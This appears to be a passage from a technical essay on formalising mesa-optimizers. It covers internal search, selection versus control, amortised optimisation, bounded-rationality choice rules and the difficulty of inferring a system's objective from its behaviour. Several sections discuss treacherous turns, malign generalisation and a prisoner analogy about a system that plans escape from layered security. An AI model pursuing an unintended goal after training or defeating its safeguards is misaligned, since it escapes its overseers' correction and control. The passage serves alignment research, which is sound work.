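The examples so far assume that the system considers at least a few possible outputs or plans. *Searching for Search* questions this assumption. It measures search in bits of optimisation, where finding one solution among 2ᴺ candidates takes N bits, and asks where those bits come from. Suppose a maze has 1,024 possible routes, so that finding the right one takes 10 bits. If a rule of thumb discards all but 32 routes and the network compares those 32, each step supplies 5 bits. In the three-candidate example, ignoring *a* supplies about 0.58 bits and comparing *b* with *c* supplies 1. Ignoring *a* goes against the model's own scores, so the total number of bits shows how far a system narrows down the candidates but not what goal the narrowing serves.

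Many of the bits can come from a compressed representation. Strong chess players remember a common arrangement of pawns as one unit. They lose their advantage in memorising positions when the pieces are placed at random, because their concepts fit only positions that tend to occur in games. A network might likewise search over concepts that leave out most of the board. Its candidates would then be hard to recognise from outside, and would look more like noise the more compressed they were.

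A system may also search over constraints. A chess player, for example, looks for threats because any good plan has to deal with them. The candidates then "may not map to solutions at all", as the post puts it, and the output map φ has nothing suitable to act on. One could write two equations, the first with Σ as the set of threats and gₓ as a measure of how serious each one is, and the second with Σ as the set of moves that meet the chosen threat. But the two searches together can fail to maximise the points saved, even when each maximises its own score exactly. Suppose there are three threats, which would lose the player 5, 4 and 3 points. The first search picks the threat worth 5 points, and the second finds the best reply to it. If one move would meet the other two threats and save 7 points, neither search considers it.

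This makes the search hard to find as well as to describe mathematically. An experimenter who looks inside a network for representations of whole solutions could miss a search over threats or subproblems. A 2024 follow-up, *Searching for Searching for Search*, calls trying to locate search in networks "conceptually fraught" and suggests it may not be worth pursuing.

### Selection and control

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019), a response to the paper by Hubinger and colleagues, attributes part of the confusion to the use of "optimisation" for two different kinds of process. A selection process, such as a training algorithm, can construct any element of its search space, get direct feedback on its quality, and try again. Earlier tries don't affect the quality of later ones, and only the final choice counts. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, takes only one path,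 so it can't try several and keep the best. Each adjustment affects both the outcome and the options that remain.

A selection process has an explicit space of possibilities, so we can compare its output with a randomly chosen element of that space. For control, the space consists of things that could have happened but didn't. An observer has to decide which of those to count, and must often infer the objective too, because the controller need not represent it. So if a pruned search is partly a controller, we should expect its Σ to depend partly on the observer.

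Demski argues that good search algorithms contain something like a controller. Deciding which candidate to evaluate next is a control problem, because every evaluation uses processing time that the algorithm can't get back. At one extreme, evaluation is so fast that the algorithm checks every candidate and returns the maximum, which is the exact case; at the other, it is so slow that the algorithm must commit to one candidate without testing it. The three-candidate model is somewhere in between, because it selects between b and c but discards a without evaluating it, as a controller would.

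Demski has no precise formal statement of the distinction between selection and control, and he finds fault with each way of sharpening it. Perfect feedback doesn't separate the two, because gradient descent selects using noisy feedback and a thermostat, which is a controller, could have perfect information. Another proposal is that choices in a selection process leave later options unchanged. This is also true of a bandit problem, where a gambler repeatedly picks between slot machines with unknown payouts, but Demski considers that a control problem because every pull costs or earns money. He prefers to distinguish offline optimisation, where only the final result counts, from online optimisation, where every result counts. Evolution is his counterexample, since it is obviously a selection process but works online. He ends by suggesting that selection and control may be two types of analysis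 more than two types of object. For example, we can analyse a chess program as a controller by asking whether it wins games, or as a selector by asking how it examines the tree of possible moves.

The 2019 definition covers only selection. Demski objects that this leaves out plants, which achieve complicated things in complicated environments without any apparent representation of a target, and perhaps guided missiles, which may track a target using a simple model of the world and fixed formulas. Trained networks can also be controllers. After training on many bandit problems, a network with fixed weights can try several machines and then stay with the best. It compares the machines by playing them and needn't simulate any of them internally. We can list its options, but they are machines in the world rather than candidates in an internal search.

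Later, in the comments on *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), Demski restated the distinction as well-defined optimisation versus optimisation under uncertainty. In a well-defined problem, the system has everything it needs to score each candidate, whereas under uncertainty it has to fill in missing information. His correspondent argued that once the objective, the data and the prior assumptions are all specified well, the only specifically inner problem left is that hidden subagents could exploit an imperfect search. Demski replied that optimisation under uncertainty is the more widely applicable concept, and that the way an algorithm fills in what it doesn't know is a natural place for such subagents to appear. If he is right, listing the examined candidates would not be enough to describe an approximate optimiser, because it is partly steered by guesses about scores it can't compute.

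### How much search does a dangerous system need?

Matthew Barnett argued in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019) that the definition of a mesa-optimizer excludes humans, although people often use humans as the standard example, with evolution as the base optimizer. Most human optimisation is implicit. Barnett wrote that a person usually considers at most three or four options for an action, so heuristics do most of the selection before the person compares any options. He also saw little reason to think that the comparison uses an explicit objective.

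Barnett also described a network that learns to move around a maze with chests and keys. Going to the nearest key is a good proxy for earning the reward, so the network learns to follow the wall until it sees a key and then go to it. It seems from outside to search for the action that yields the most keys, but the only selection inside it is the maximum over the output layer. The network could still pursue keys competently when the developers want something else. Barnett therefore preferred to talk about "malign generalization", in which a system trained to do one thing does another in deployment, with results so bad that we would rather it had failed completely.

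One reply disputed the claim that the selection stage matters little in humans. It argued that if comparing alternatives continually trains the heuristics, then selection shapes behaviour even when the immediate decision is heuristic. Another reply compared three prisoners. Alice thinks about nothing except escape. Carol would walk out through an open door but makes no plans to escape. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and works on escape for one. Bob mostly behaves like Carol, but he poses a security risk similar to Alice's. If the prison has five layers of security that each work 90% of the time, Carol has a 99.999% chance of staying inside, whereas Bob will arrange for all five to fail together. The commenter would therefore ask whether search in pursuit of a misaligned goal explains any non-negligible part of a system's behaviour, rather than all of it.

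The analogy is persuasive about risk, but it makes the mathematics harder. An equation for Bob would need a Σ that exists for one hour a day, and it would also have to describe how what he learns in that hour affects the other 23.

A third commenter, who wanted to keep talk of goals, separated two claims that the term "mesa-optimizer" combines. The first is that trained agents are well described as optimizers, and the second is that their goals, whatever goals turn out to be, can differ from the reward used to select them. The second claim can be true even if the first is false, and stating it doesn't require Σ. It does require an account of goals, and most existing accounts start from behaviour.

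### Amortised optimisation

The grandmaster's heuristics and the key-seeking network both use the results of past optimisation without repeating it. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, another post from Conjecture, calls this amortised optimisation, taking the word "amortised" from Bayesian statistics. An amortised optimiser applies a learned map from inputs to solutions, whereas a direct optimiser works to maximise a particular objective for each new case.

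In the notation of the exact equation, a direct optimiser computes argmax gₓ(σ) over Σ afresh for every input x. An amortised one uses a function h with weights w, where h(x; w) is a candidate. One way to train it is to choose

w∗ = argmax over w of E[gₓ(h(x; w))]

with the average taken over training inputs. When the network is in use, it outputs φ(h(x; w∗)). It produces one candidate and compares it with nothing. The maximum is now over weights, and it belongs to the training process. The objective gₓ might exist only in the training program, with no trace of it in the network. Calling the network an exact optimiser over a set of one candidate would be true and worthless, for the reason that any objective fits such a set. Calling it a bad search over all of Σ would credit it with a search that it doesn't run.

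A sharper way to describe such a network is to compare it with the slower procedure it replaces. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, give two definitions for this purpose. Start with a fast model, such as a network, and a slow procedure P that calls the model, perhaps many times, to produce a better answer. Another setting of the network's weights internalises the procedure if it gives the same output as P on every input and runs faster on every input. This exact version rarely holds in practice, so they also define distributional internalisation. Let D be a distribution of inputs with correct answers and let the risk of a model be its average loss on D. The new model internalises P distributionally if it is faster on every input and

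|risk(new model) − risk(P)| ≤ ε

for some chosen tolerance ε.

Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program trained a fast model to match the results of a slower procedure. The fast model is a weighted sum of features of the board. The slow procedure looks two moves ahead, scores the resulting positions with the fast model, and picks the program's best move assuming the opponent makes the reply that is worst for the program. Training adjusts the weights so that the sum for the current position matches the result of this lookahead. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, did something similar with a network and a tree search. The network learned to match the search's move probabilities and the results of games, and the improved network then guided a stronger search. The whole program is a direct optimiser when it plays, while the network on its own is amortised. *Gradient descent doesn't select for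 inner search* describes the equivalent network in AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, as more confusing than other cases. That network probably doesn't search, but since it learned to imitate a search, it might misgeneralise as a search would.

Distributional internalisation is an advance for describing heuristics because it needs no Σ, but it is a weak condition. If the slow procedure errs on 10% of inputs and the fast model errs on a different 10%, their risks are equal and the definition holds for any ε, although they disagree on a fifth of all inputs. The risk also depends only on whether answers to the task are correct, and not on the objective by which the slow procedure compares its candidates, so a model could internalise a search in this sense without inheriting the search's mesa-objective. Finally, the definition doesn't constrain the model's accuracy on inputs that D doesn't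 cover, where the difference between two objectives tends to show.

Experiments by Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that the last gap matters. They trained transformers to follow simple machines whose state changes with every input symbol, such as a counter that adds up numbers and keeps the remainder after division by n. The transformers first learned to write out each intermediate state, and training then gradually removed these written steps until the network gave the final state at once. As the steps disappeared, accuracy often got worse on sequences drawn from a different distribution. Some of the transformers had only four layers for 15 to 25 steps, so one that succeeded couldn't have used a separate layer for each step. Wider networks also internalised the task more reliably than deeper ones of the same size, which is evidence against the idea that the written steps simply move into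 successive layers. These machines don't search, so the results apply only by analogy to a network that has absorbed a search. Still, they show that a fast model can reproduce a slow procedure's answers by a different method, and that this method can fail where the slow procedure would not.

### Definitions that do without internal search

In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Demski judged the 2019 definition too vague for formal purposes because nobody had said what "internal search" means. He proposed choosing substitutes by what they would let researchers prove. He calls a substitute tight if it includes more than necessary, so that ruling it out guarantees that the dangerous behaviour is ruled out too. That behaviour is performing well in training and then competently pursuing unintended goals after deployment, which he calls a treacherous turn even when it involves no deliberate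 deception.

Demski's first substitute is generalisation accuracy, which treats a treacherous turn as an ordinary error on new data. A strong enough guarantee against errors would therefore exclude treacherous turns too, and researchers can use existing machine learning theory. But this definition leaves out all the details of the problem. It doesn't distinguish a bad search from a bad objective, so an agent that gets lost in a maze and an agent that walks skilfully to the wrong object both count as making an error.

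A guarantee that errors are rare may also be too weak. A system that errs once in a million decisions could still err at the worst possible moment, and a system pursuing its own goal might choose that moment. Demski's second substitute, importance-weighted accuracy, counts errors more heavily where they do more damage. He doesn't say whether it is tight. It should be tight if the guarantee is strong and the weights are high wherever an error would be catastrophic, but someone must know in advance which decisions those are. Like plain accuracy, it doesn't describe how the system reaches its decisions.

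The third substitute is significant inference during deployment. If a mesa-optimizer has to plan, one might exclude it by limiting the number of layers or the running time. Demski leaves open whether this is tight. The key-seeking network suggests that it isn't, since a network can follow a harmful heuristic with very little computation. Demski describes other problems with limits on running time elsewhere in the prospectus. A human brain spends roughly the same maximum effort on each successive output, so a limit on how fast computation grows with the length of the output wouldn't exclude human-like intelligence. A system that runs for years could also do a dangerous calculation a little at a time. And a limit strict enough to prevent all planning would also prevent useful planning.

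The last substitute is explicit representation of goals. The intuition is that a system needs a compressed representation of an unintended goal, not just a collection of responses to particular situations, to pursue that goal competently in new situations. Demski says that this argument, too, may have exceptions. A plant has no apparent representation of a target, and a network that generates only routes to red things may never represent redness as something to achieve. This substitute stays closest to the original idea of a mesa-objective and does not need the search space Σ, but it leaves "explicit" as undefined as "internal search" was.

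## The selection rule when the best candidate is not always chosen

Suppose the search space Σ is settled, but the model sometimes picks a candidate other than the best one. We then need to replace argmax in the equation m(x) = φ(argmax gₓ) with a weaker rule. Economists and AI researchers have proposed several, mostly to describe people or to design software agents, and each is based on a different assumption about what mistakes are like. The three-candidate example shows how they differ. Candidates a, b and c score 3, 1 and 2 respectively, and a and b lead to left while c leads to right. The input stays fixed, so we write g for gₓ.

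### Settling for good enough

The mildest change is to require only that the selected candidate, σ̂, comes within some margin ε of the best:

g(σ̂) ≥ max g − ε

*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) lists this rule, ε-optimality, among the standard ways of weakening perfect rationality. With ε = 1, the model may pick a or c but not b. The rule limits how large a mistake can be, without any assumption about how often mistakes happen or why. If the chosen candidate is within ε of the best candidate, its output is also within ε of the best output. This is because the transported objective uₘ scores each output by its best candidate, so an output scores at least as much as the candidate that produced it. The converse fails, because a model that picks b produces the best output, left, even though b scores 2 points less than the best candidate.

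Choosing ε is difficult. Doubling every score leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but doubles the ε needed to describe it. And because ε has to cover the worst mistake, a model that falls 100 points short of the best score on one input in a million needs the same ε as one that falls 100 points short on every input.

In satisficing, which Herbert Simon proposed in the 1950s as a description of human decision-making, the mistakes come from stopping early. The chooser considers candidates in some order and takes the first one with g(σ) ≥ t, where t is a preset aspiration level. If t is 2, the model picks whichever of a and c comes up first. The choice between acceptable candidates therefore depends entirely on the order, which the rule doesn't specify.

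The rule also uses g only to check whether a candidate scores at least t, so an objective that assigns 1 to every score of at least t and 0 to everything else would produce exactly the same choices. To attribute g to the model rather than this coarser objective, we would need evidence that t can move, for example that the model accepts only higher-scoring candidates when it has more time. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, credit Simon's work with descriptive value but note that it produced no general account of how a limited agent should be designed.

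### A random draw from the top fraction

Quantilising replaces the threshold with a fraction. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it as a safer design for powerful AI systems, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her results. The designer supplies a base distribution p₀ over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. A q-quantilizer, as *When to use quantilization* defines it, returns a random action from the top q proportion of that distribution, sorted by expected utility. In the notation used here,

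p(σ) = p₀(σ)/q for candidates in the top fraction, and 0 for the rest

with the weight of a candidate on the boundary split as needed. If the base distribution treats a, b and c equally and q is 2/3, the model picks a and c half the time each.

No candidate becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under p₀. So if the utility function leaves out some harm, the expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times that from drawing directly from p₀. Taylor's proposal also responds to the objection that a satisficer might build a maximiser, since maximising is a very effective way to get a good enough result. A quantilizer is unlikely to build one if doing so is rare under p₀. Taylor also found that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that the bound multiplies across decisions. With q = 0.1, a sequence of actions over three separate decisions can become a thousand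 times as likely as under p₀.

The rule is a rather odd description of a faulty search. It assumes that the model never chooses a candidate below the cut-off and that differences above it don't affect the choice, so a is no more likely to be chosen than c. The value of q also means little without the base distribution. If we add three more candidates that score 1, again with equal weights, the top two-thirds contains four of the six candidates. Half the draws then score 1, although q and the good candidates haven't changed.

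### Softmax choice

The most widely used rule makes better candidates more likely without excluding any:

p(σ) = exp(βg(σ)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(βg) over all candidates, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Researchers who model human behaviour call this Boltzmann rationality. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains, raising β from zero to infinity takes the chooser from completely random choice to perfect choice. With β = 1 the model picks a with probability 0.665, c with 0.245 and b with 0.090. With β = 5 it picks a more than 99% of the time.

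Negative values of β favour low scores. As β goes to minus infinity, the rule becomes argmin, as in Filan's maze program with the mislabelled maximiser. Since βg equals (−β)(−g), the formula is the same for minimising g as for maximising −g.

Softmax choice makes small mistakes more common than large ones. It can arise from exact selection with noisy scores. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, cite a result by the economist Daniel McFadden that if independent noise from an extreme value distribution is added to each score and the chooser takes the highest total, the choices follow the softmax formula.

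Ortega and Braun derive the formula differently, from a trade-off between choosing well and the effort of choosing. The chooser starts with a prior p₀, the probability of picking each candidate before deliberation, and deliberation changes p₀ into p. They assume that the effort of narrowing the options to a set depends only on the set's prior probability, that effort adds up over successive steps, and that less probable sets take more effort. Only an effort of −(1/β) ln(probability) meets all three conditions. Ortega and colleagues give the example of someone who draws at random until hitting a target with probability 1/8. This takes eight draws on average, and the effort is proportional to the logarithm of that number.

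For a whole distribution p, the cost is (1/β) D(p‖p₀). Here D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of ln(p/p₀) when candidates are drawn from p. It is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The chooser maximises expected score minus cost:

F(p) = E[g(σ)] − (1/β) D(p‖p₀), with σ drawn from p

To find the maximum, define a new distribution

p∗(σ) = p₀(σ) exp(βg(σ)) / Z

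where Z is now the sum of p₀(σ) exp(βg(σ)). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

g(σ) = (1/β) ln(p∗(σ)/p₀(σ)) + (1/β) ln Z

Put this expression for g into F(p). The terms in p₀ cancel, which leaves

F(p) = (1/β) ln Z − (1/β) D(p‖p∗)

The first term doesn't depend on p, and the second is zero when p = p∗ and negative otherwise. So p∗ is the best distribution, and it is the softmax formula when the prior treats all candidates equally. In the example with β = 1 and equal prior weights, always picking a has an expected score of 3 and a penalty of ln 3, for a net value of about 1.90. Picking at random has no penalty and a net value of 2. Softmax choice has an expected score of about 2.58 and a penalty of 0.27, for a net value of 2.31.

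On a literal reading, this makes the chooser's problem harder. It used to maximise g, and now it must maximise g minus a cost. Doing that takes effort, which has its own cost to account for, and so on without end. Ortega and Braun reply that the chooser needn't reason about its limits. It searches until its resources run out, and the trade-off is an observer's description of the result. Ortega and colleagues give a procedure that fits this reply, in which the model draws a candidate from the prior and accepts it with probability exp(β(g(σ) − g∗)), where g∗ is at least the highest possible score. If the model rejects the candidate, it draws again. With β = 1 and g∗ = 3, it accepts a every time it draws it, c 37% of the time and b 14% of the time, and needs about two draws on average. The results follow the softmax formula exactly, though the model never compares two candidates, but it does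 need to know an upper limit on the scores.

Ortega and Braun also treat β as a measure of search effort, much like the number of candidates drawn by a chooser that keeps the best one. They prove that the softmax rule and this best-of-several rule become exponentially close as the number grows. But both rules then pick the best candidate almost every time, so the result shows little about shorter searches. A chooser that keeps the best of three random draws picks a in about 70% of cases, c in 26% and b in 4%. These figures depend only on how the candidates rank. If a scored 300 instead of 3, they would stay the same, while a softmax chooser with β = 1 would practically always pick a.

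Gottwald and Braun (2020) also point out in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* that the cost depends only on the distributions before and after deliberation. It therefore ignores how the chooser got from one to the other, and a single cost can't show how to weigh time against memory. They regard the trade-off as a standard for comparison and generally not as a mechanism.

### What softmax does to the transported objective

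The commenter's reconstruction transported an exact mesa-objective to outputs by taking a maximum. None of the works cited here does the same for softmax choice, so the following derivation is original, though elementary. The probability of an output o is the total probability of the candidates that φ sends to it. Define

vₘ(o) = (1/β) ln(the sum of exp(βg(σ)) over all σ with φ(σ) = o)

Then the probability of o is exp(βvₘ(o))/Z, so the outputs also follow a softmax rule, with vₘ as their score. As β grows, vₘ approaches the maximum, uₘ.

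In the example with β = 1, vₘ is ln(e³ + e¹) ≈ 3.13 for left and 2 for right, and the model outputs left with probability 0.755. Candidate b now matters. Raising its score from 1 to 2.9 has no effect on uₘ, but it raises vₘ for left to 3.64 and the probability of left to 0.84. (This log-sum-exp is not the softmax average that TreeQN uses to pass values up its tree. The average never exceeds the best score, and the log-sum-exp never falls below it.)

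The formula also gives an output a higher value when more candidates lead to it. Suppose left has one candidate that scores 3, and right has three identical candidates that each score 2.5. An exact optimiser goes left. Under softmax choice with β = 1, vₘ is 3 for left and 2.5 + ln 3 ≈ 3.60 for right, so the model goes right about 65% of the time. In general, n equally good candidates add (ln n)/β to the value of an output. In a maze scored by minus the number of steps, again with β = 1, a corridor with a thousand 16-step routes to the exit would have a higher value than a corridor with a single 10-step route.

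In McFadden's result, the noise is independent for each candidate, so three copies of a candidate have three chances of a lucky score. If the copies shared the same noise, they would together be chosen as often as a single copy.

*LESS is More* (2020) discusses the same effect in predicting where people will go. If one route leads left and an equally good one leads right, the Boltzmann model predicts left with probability 0.5. With three similar routes on the right, the probability of left drops to 0.25, although adding similar routes hardly seems a reason to expect people to go left less often. The paper traces the problem to an axiom of the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, which was meant for choices between distinct options, and proposes a model that corrects for similarity.

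For a model that chooses this way, vₘ predicts the outputs correctly. But its values now depend on how often Σ represents each output, as well as on how good the output is by the model's own scoring. Whether three nearly identical routes count as one candidate or three is often a matter of convention.

A prior can remove the dependence. Ortega and colleagues show that dividing an option into smaller ones changes nothing if the parts share the original prior weight and the option's value is

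(1/β) ln(the average of exp(βg) over its parts, weighted by the prior)

If left and right each have a prior weight of 1/2, and the three copies share right's half, the values are 3 for left and 2.5 for right, and the model goes left 62% of the time. However, a poor candidate now lowers the value of its output. In the original example, if a and b share left's half equally, left's value falls from 3.13 to 2.43.

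The correct version depends on how the network generates candidates. A network that proposes whole routes at random favours directions with many routes, but one that first picks a direction and then a route within it does not necessarily do so. The prior can also affect the choice in the same way as an objective. With β = 1, multiplying a candidate's prior weight by e (about 2.72) has the same effect as adding 1 to its score.

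### Choosers with a limited repertoire

So far the chooser could adopt any distribution over candidates, but a real network may be able to produce only the distributions in some family Q. The formula for F(p) shows that F falls short of its maximum by (1/β) D(p‖p∗), so the best available choice is the member of Q with the smallest divergence from p∗.

Restricting how a network chooses can make it appear to have a preference. Suppose a plan has two steps, each left or right. Going the same way twice scores 5, and mixing the directions scores 0 because the model hits a wall. With β = 1 and equal prior weights, an unrestricted softmax chooser goes left twice on just under half its attempts and right twice equally often. Now suppose the network has to choose each step independently of the other. If it chose left and right with equal probability, it would hit the wall half the time. The best it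 can do is go left with probability 0.993 at each step, or right with the same probability. An observer would probably conclude that it strongly prefers one direction, although g scores them equally. Even if going right twice scored 5.2, a training process that adjusted one step at a time could stay stuck on left.

Statisticians often make a similar independence assumption, called a mean-field approximation, to simplify calculations. Gottwald and Braun found that agents that treat successive states of the world as independent may fail to show goal-directed behaviour even when navigating a simple grid.

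*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) contrasts two views of an agent that has a model of the world and receives observations that depend on a hidden state. The utility maximiser updates its beliefs about that state exactly, by Bayes's rule, and then picks the policy with the highest expected utility. The active predictor can hold only beliefs from a family Q, called a variational family. After an observation, it adopts the belief in Q with the smallest divergence from the exact Bayesian one. If Q contains every distribution, the two agents hold the same beliefs.

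The predictor's goal is also a distribution, over preferred observations. Levine's example is a creature that expects a body temperature of 37°C, finds cold surprising and puts on a coat. The logarithm of the goal distribution serves as a utility function. The predictor looks for a policy that makes its observations likely under that distribution and gives it information about the hidden state.

The mathematics is the same as for the limited chooser, but Levine's Q limits the agent's beliefs rather than its choices. The active predictor still picks the policy that is best by its own calculation. In the exact equation, argmax can stay and the error moves into g, because the agent computes its scores from approximate beliefs. Levine imagines a delivery drone whose map labels a highway as the destination. The drone may choose its route without error and still deliver the pizza to the highway.

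One drawback of moving the error is that it makes a shortcut part of the objective. A utility maximiser values information only for its later use, and working out that use takes a lot of planning. The predictor values information directly, one step ahead, which Levine describes as a substitute for that planning that takes less computation. Gottwald and Braun identify a more serious problem in the most popular version of active inference, the neuroscientific theory behind the predictor. In that version, the value of an action depends on approximate beliefs that the agent is still adjusting, so the target changes during the optimisation and there may be no single fixed objective to call g.

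### Mistakes that aren't random

Suppose the model never examines a, so it picks c every time even though a scores higher. If the prior treats the candidates equally, softmax choice gives c the probability 1/(1 + e^β + e^−β), which reaches its maximum of 1/3 only when β = 0. The closest softmax description of a model that always makes the same choice is therefore one that chooses at random. Quantilising with equal base weights fits slightly better, but it can pick c at most half the time.

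ε-optimality and satisficing do allow the behaviour, with ε = 1 or with an order that puts c ahead of a. But they would equally allow a model that always picks a, and neither predicts that the same mistake will recur.

*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces the constant β with a function of the state, β(s), so that a person can be careful in some situations and careless in others. This captures some structure in people's mistakes but not the blind spot, because the limit of 1/3 holds whatever value β takes in a given state.

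The softmax and quantilising rules are normally applied as if each choice were an independent random draw. Suppose two maze-solvers each fail on 10% of mazes. One fails at random, and the other fails on exactly those mazes where the shortest route begins with a step away from the exit. Running the first solver several times on a maze and taking a majority vote removes most of its mistakes, but the second repeats its mistake on every run. If training includes none of the mazes the second solver fails on, it will look perfect until deployment.

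Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, address this by making whole policies random instead of single choices. In a small example, an observer considers three policies: always a, always b and always c. After seeing c once, the observer expects c again. Laidlaw and Dragan report that their method predicts human behaviour as well as models trained to imitate people, with far less data. But it requires a distribution over policies that includes the right kinds of mistake. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* concludes that noisy rationality can't cover all the ways people fall short of optimal choice.

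The general softmax formula can represent the blind spot exactly if the prior weight of a is zero. The model then picks c nearly always when β is large. But setting the prior to zero amounts to removing a from Σ, so the description fits only because it no longer treats picking c as a mistake.

### The best program for the machine

Russell and Subramanian reject perfect rationality as a standard. A perfectly rational agent takes the best action at every moment, but working out the best action takes time, so such an agent can exist only in trivial environments. They also reject the weaker requirement that an agent eventually return the action that was best when it started deliberating. A chess program could meet that requirement by searching every line of play to the end, but it would lose every game on time. Optimising each deliberation separately doesn't help either, because deciding how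 to deliberate is often harder than the original decision.

They therefore apply optimality to the program. For a machine M and a set of environments E, a bounded-optimal agent runs

l∗ = argmax over l in L of V(l, M, E)

where L is the set of programs that M can run and V is the expected utility of what happens when M runs program l. Argmax is back, but it ranges over programs and no longer over candidates inside one program. A best program always exists when L is finite. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many chess programs, and at least one of them has the best expected results under tournament conditions.

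In one example, an agent can run three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. A deadline falls at a random moment within ten seconds, and the agent must then use the best answer it has. Running the procedures in order yields 0.25 on average, and so does running only the 5-second procedure. Running only the 7-second procedure, which produces the best answer, yields 0.21 because it often misses the deadline.

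Bounded optimality can describe a model that consistently misses the best candidate, without treating the error as random. Suppose a model has time to evaluate only two of its three candidates and must pick one of those two. Candidate c always scores 2. Candidate a scores 3 on one input in a hundred and otherwise 0, and b scores 4 on one input in ten and otherwise 1. A program that compares a with c averages 2.01, and one that compares b with c averages 2.2. The best program never evaluates a, so on an input where a scores 3, b scores 1 and c scores 2, it always picks c even though a is better.

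This explains why a sensible system might have fixed faults, but it doesn't identify the system's own objective. Russell and Subramanian treat utility as external to the agent. It defines the designer's problem, and the agent doesn't need to represent it. Their definition closely matches the idealised account of training when applied to a trained network with the base objective as V. A network made only of heuristics could be bounded-optimal in that sense without having a mesa-objective.

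To describe a mesa-optimizer, one could replace V with the average of the transported mesa-objective uₘ. The claim would then be that no other program for the same machine does better on average by the mesa-objective. This claim is precise and allows for systematic mistakes, but it depends heavily on what counts as the machine. If M can run only one program, that program is trivially optimal for every objective. If M can run every setting of the network's weights, the claim is no longer trivial, but it may well be false, because training rewards success on the base objective and gives no general reason to expect the network to be the best program for its own objective.

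## Telling the objective apart from the mistakes

The selection rules so far predict choices from an objective. An observer of a trained network has to infer the objective from its choices, usually without knowing what kind of mistakes the network makes. The same output can fit opposite objectives, as in the three-candidate model.

Even an exact optimiser's behaviour can fit several objectives, as with the agent trained in mazes where every door was red, but a maze with blue doors would separate the possibilities in that case. Mistakes add an ambiguity that no change of environment is sure to remove. This affects the definition of the behavioural objective as what perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from behaviour, because that method can't recover an objective without assuming how the system's behaviour depends on it.

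### Planners and rewards

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits a policy π into a reward function R, which gives a number to each action in each state, and a planner p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π. R corresponds to the mesa-objective in the exact equation, and p covers the search space, the selection rule and the output map, along with every bias and blind spot. The paper is about human preferences, but its theorems apply to any policy.

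Even if an observer knows the policy π completely, and so can predict the action in every state, every reward function is compatible with every policy. To prove this, take any reward function R and let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π.

This ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to act on the inferred reward function, such as a designer of an AI assistant. The regret of a policy is the gap between the reward it earns and the most that any policy could earn. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the assistant follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward function. Behaviour alone can't rule out that this reward function is the true one.

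When several hypotheses fit equally well, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the planner and reward function together. They construct three pairs that are simple but useless. In the first, the planner always returns π and the reward function is zero everywhere. In the second, the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward function, like the bottle cap's objective, gives 1 to whatever π does and 0 to everything else. The third negates that reward function and has the planner minimise it. If the three-candidate model goes right, the first pair describes it as having no objective and going right anyway, the second as maximising a function that gives right 1 and left 0, and the third as minimising a function that gives right −1 and left 0.

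These pairs are simple for the following reason. Take the shortest pair compatible with π. A short program can apply its planner to its reward function to get π, and another short program can build any of the three useless pairs from π. Each of them is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest compatible pair. (How much longer depends on the programming language, so the result assumes a language in which these basic steps are short.)

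The same construction works on the true pair (p, R). Let −p be the planner that does with R what p does with −R. Then −p applied to −R gives π again, so (−p, −R) fits whenever (p, R) does. The two pairs have almost the same complexity, so a preference for simplicity can't settle whether a system is pursuing something or avoiding it. Filan's maze program is an example, with its utility for long paths and its mislabelled maximiser.

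Armstrong and Mindermann also considered penalising long running times. This doesn't rule out the planner that ignores its input, because that planner runs about as fast as the policy. Another suggestion is to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That excludes the three useless pairs, but one could still divide the states into two sets and use a different useless pair on each, which spreads the complexity between planner and reward.

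The argument is weaker for the useless pairs other than the negated one. They are a problem only if the true pair is noticeably more complex than they are, and Armstrong and Mindermann rely on qualitative reasons to show that it is. For example, a reasonable account of a person must specify why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which behaviour is rational. One critic of the paper replied that the true pair could be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the policy. In that case the useless pairs, which are built from the policy, would be slightly longer than the true one.

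This reply is somewhat persuasive for trained networks. If a network contains a compact search routine and a compact objective, the shortest description of its behaviour may well be that routine applied to that objective. If it contains a stack of heuristics, there may be no short pair of routine and objective that counts as the true one. In both cases the negated pair is as simple as the original.

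### Extra assumptions and internal evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward function that observation can't supply. One candidate is that a system does better than random behaviour by its own objective. This rules out the negated pair, because a policy that scores above random under R scores below random under −R. But it still allows the bottle cap's objective, under which every policy is perfect. People must share many such assumptions, since they often agree about each other's motives and mistakes.

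The alternative is to look at how the system reaches its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player, Alice, who has a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and think, based on the odds, that Bob doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he does. Both explanations fit her call, even though their reward functions are exact negatives of each other in this hand.

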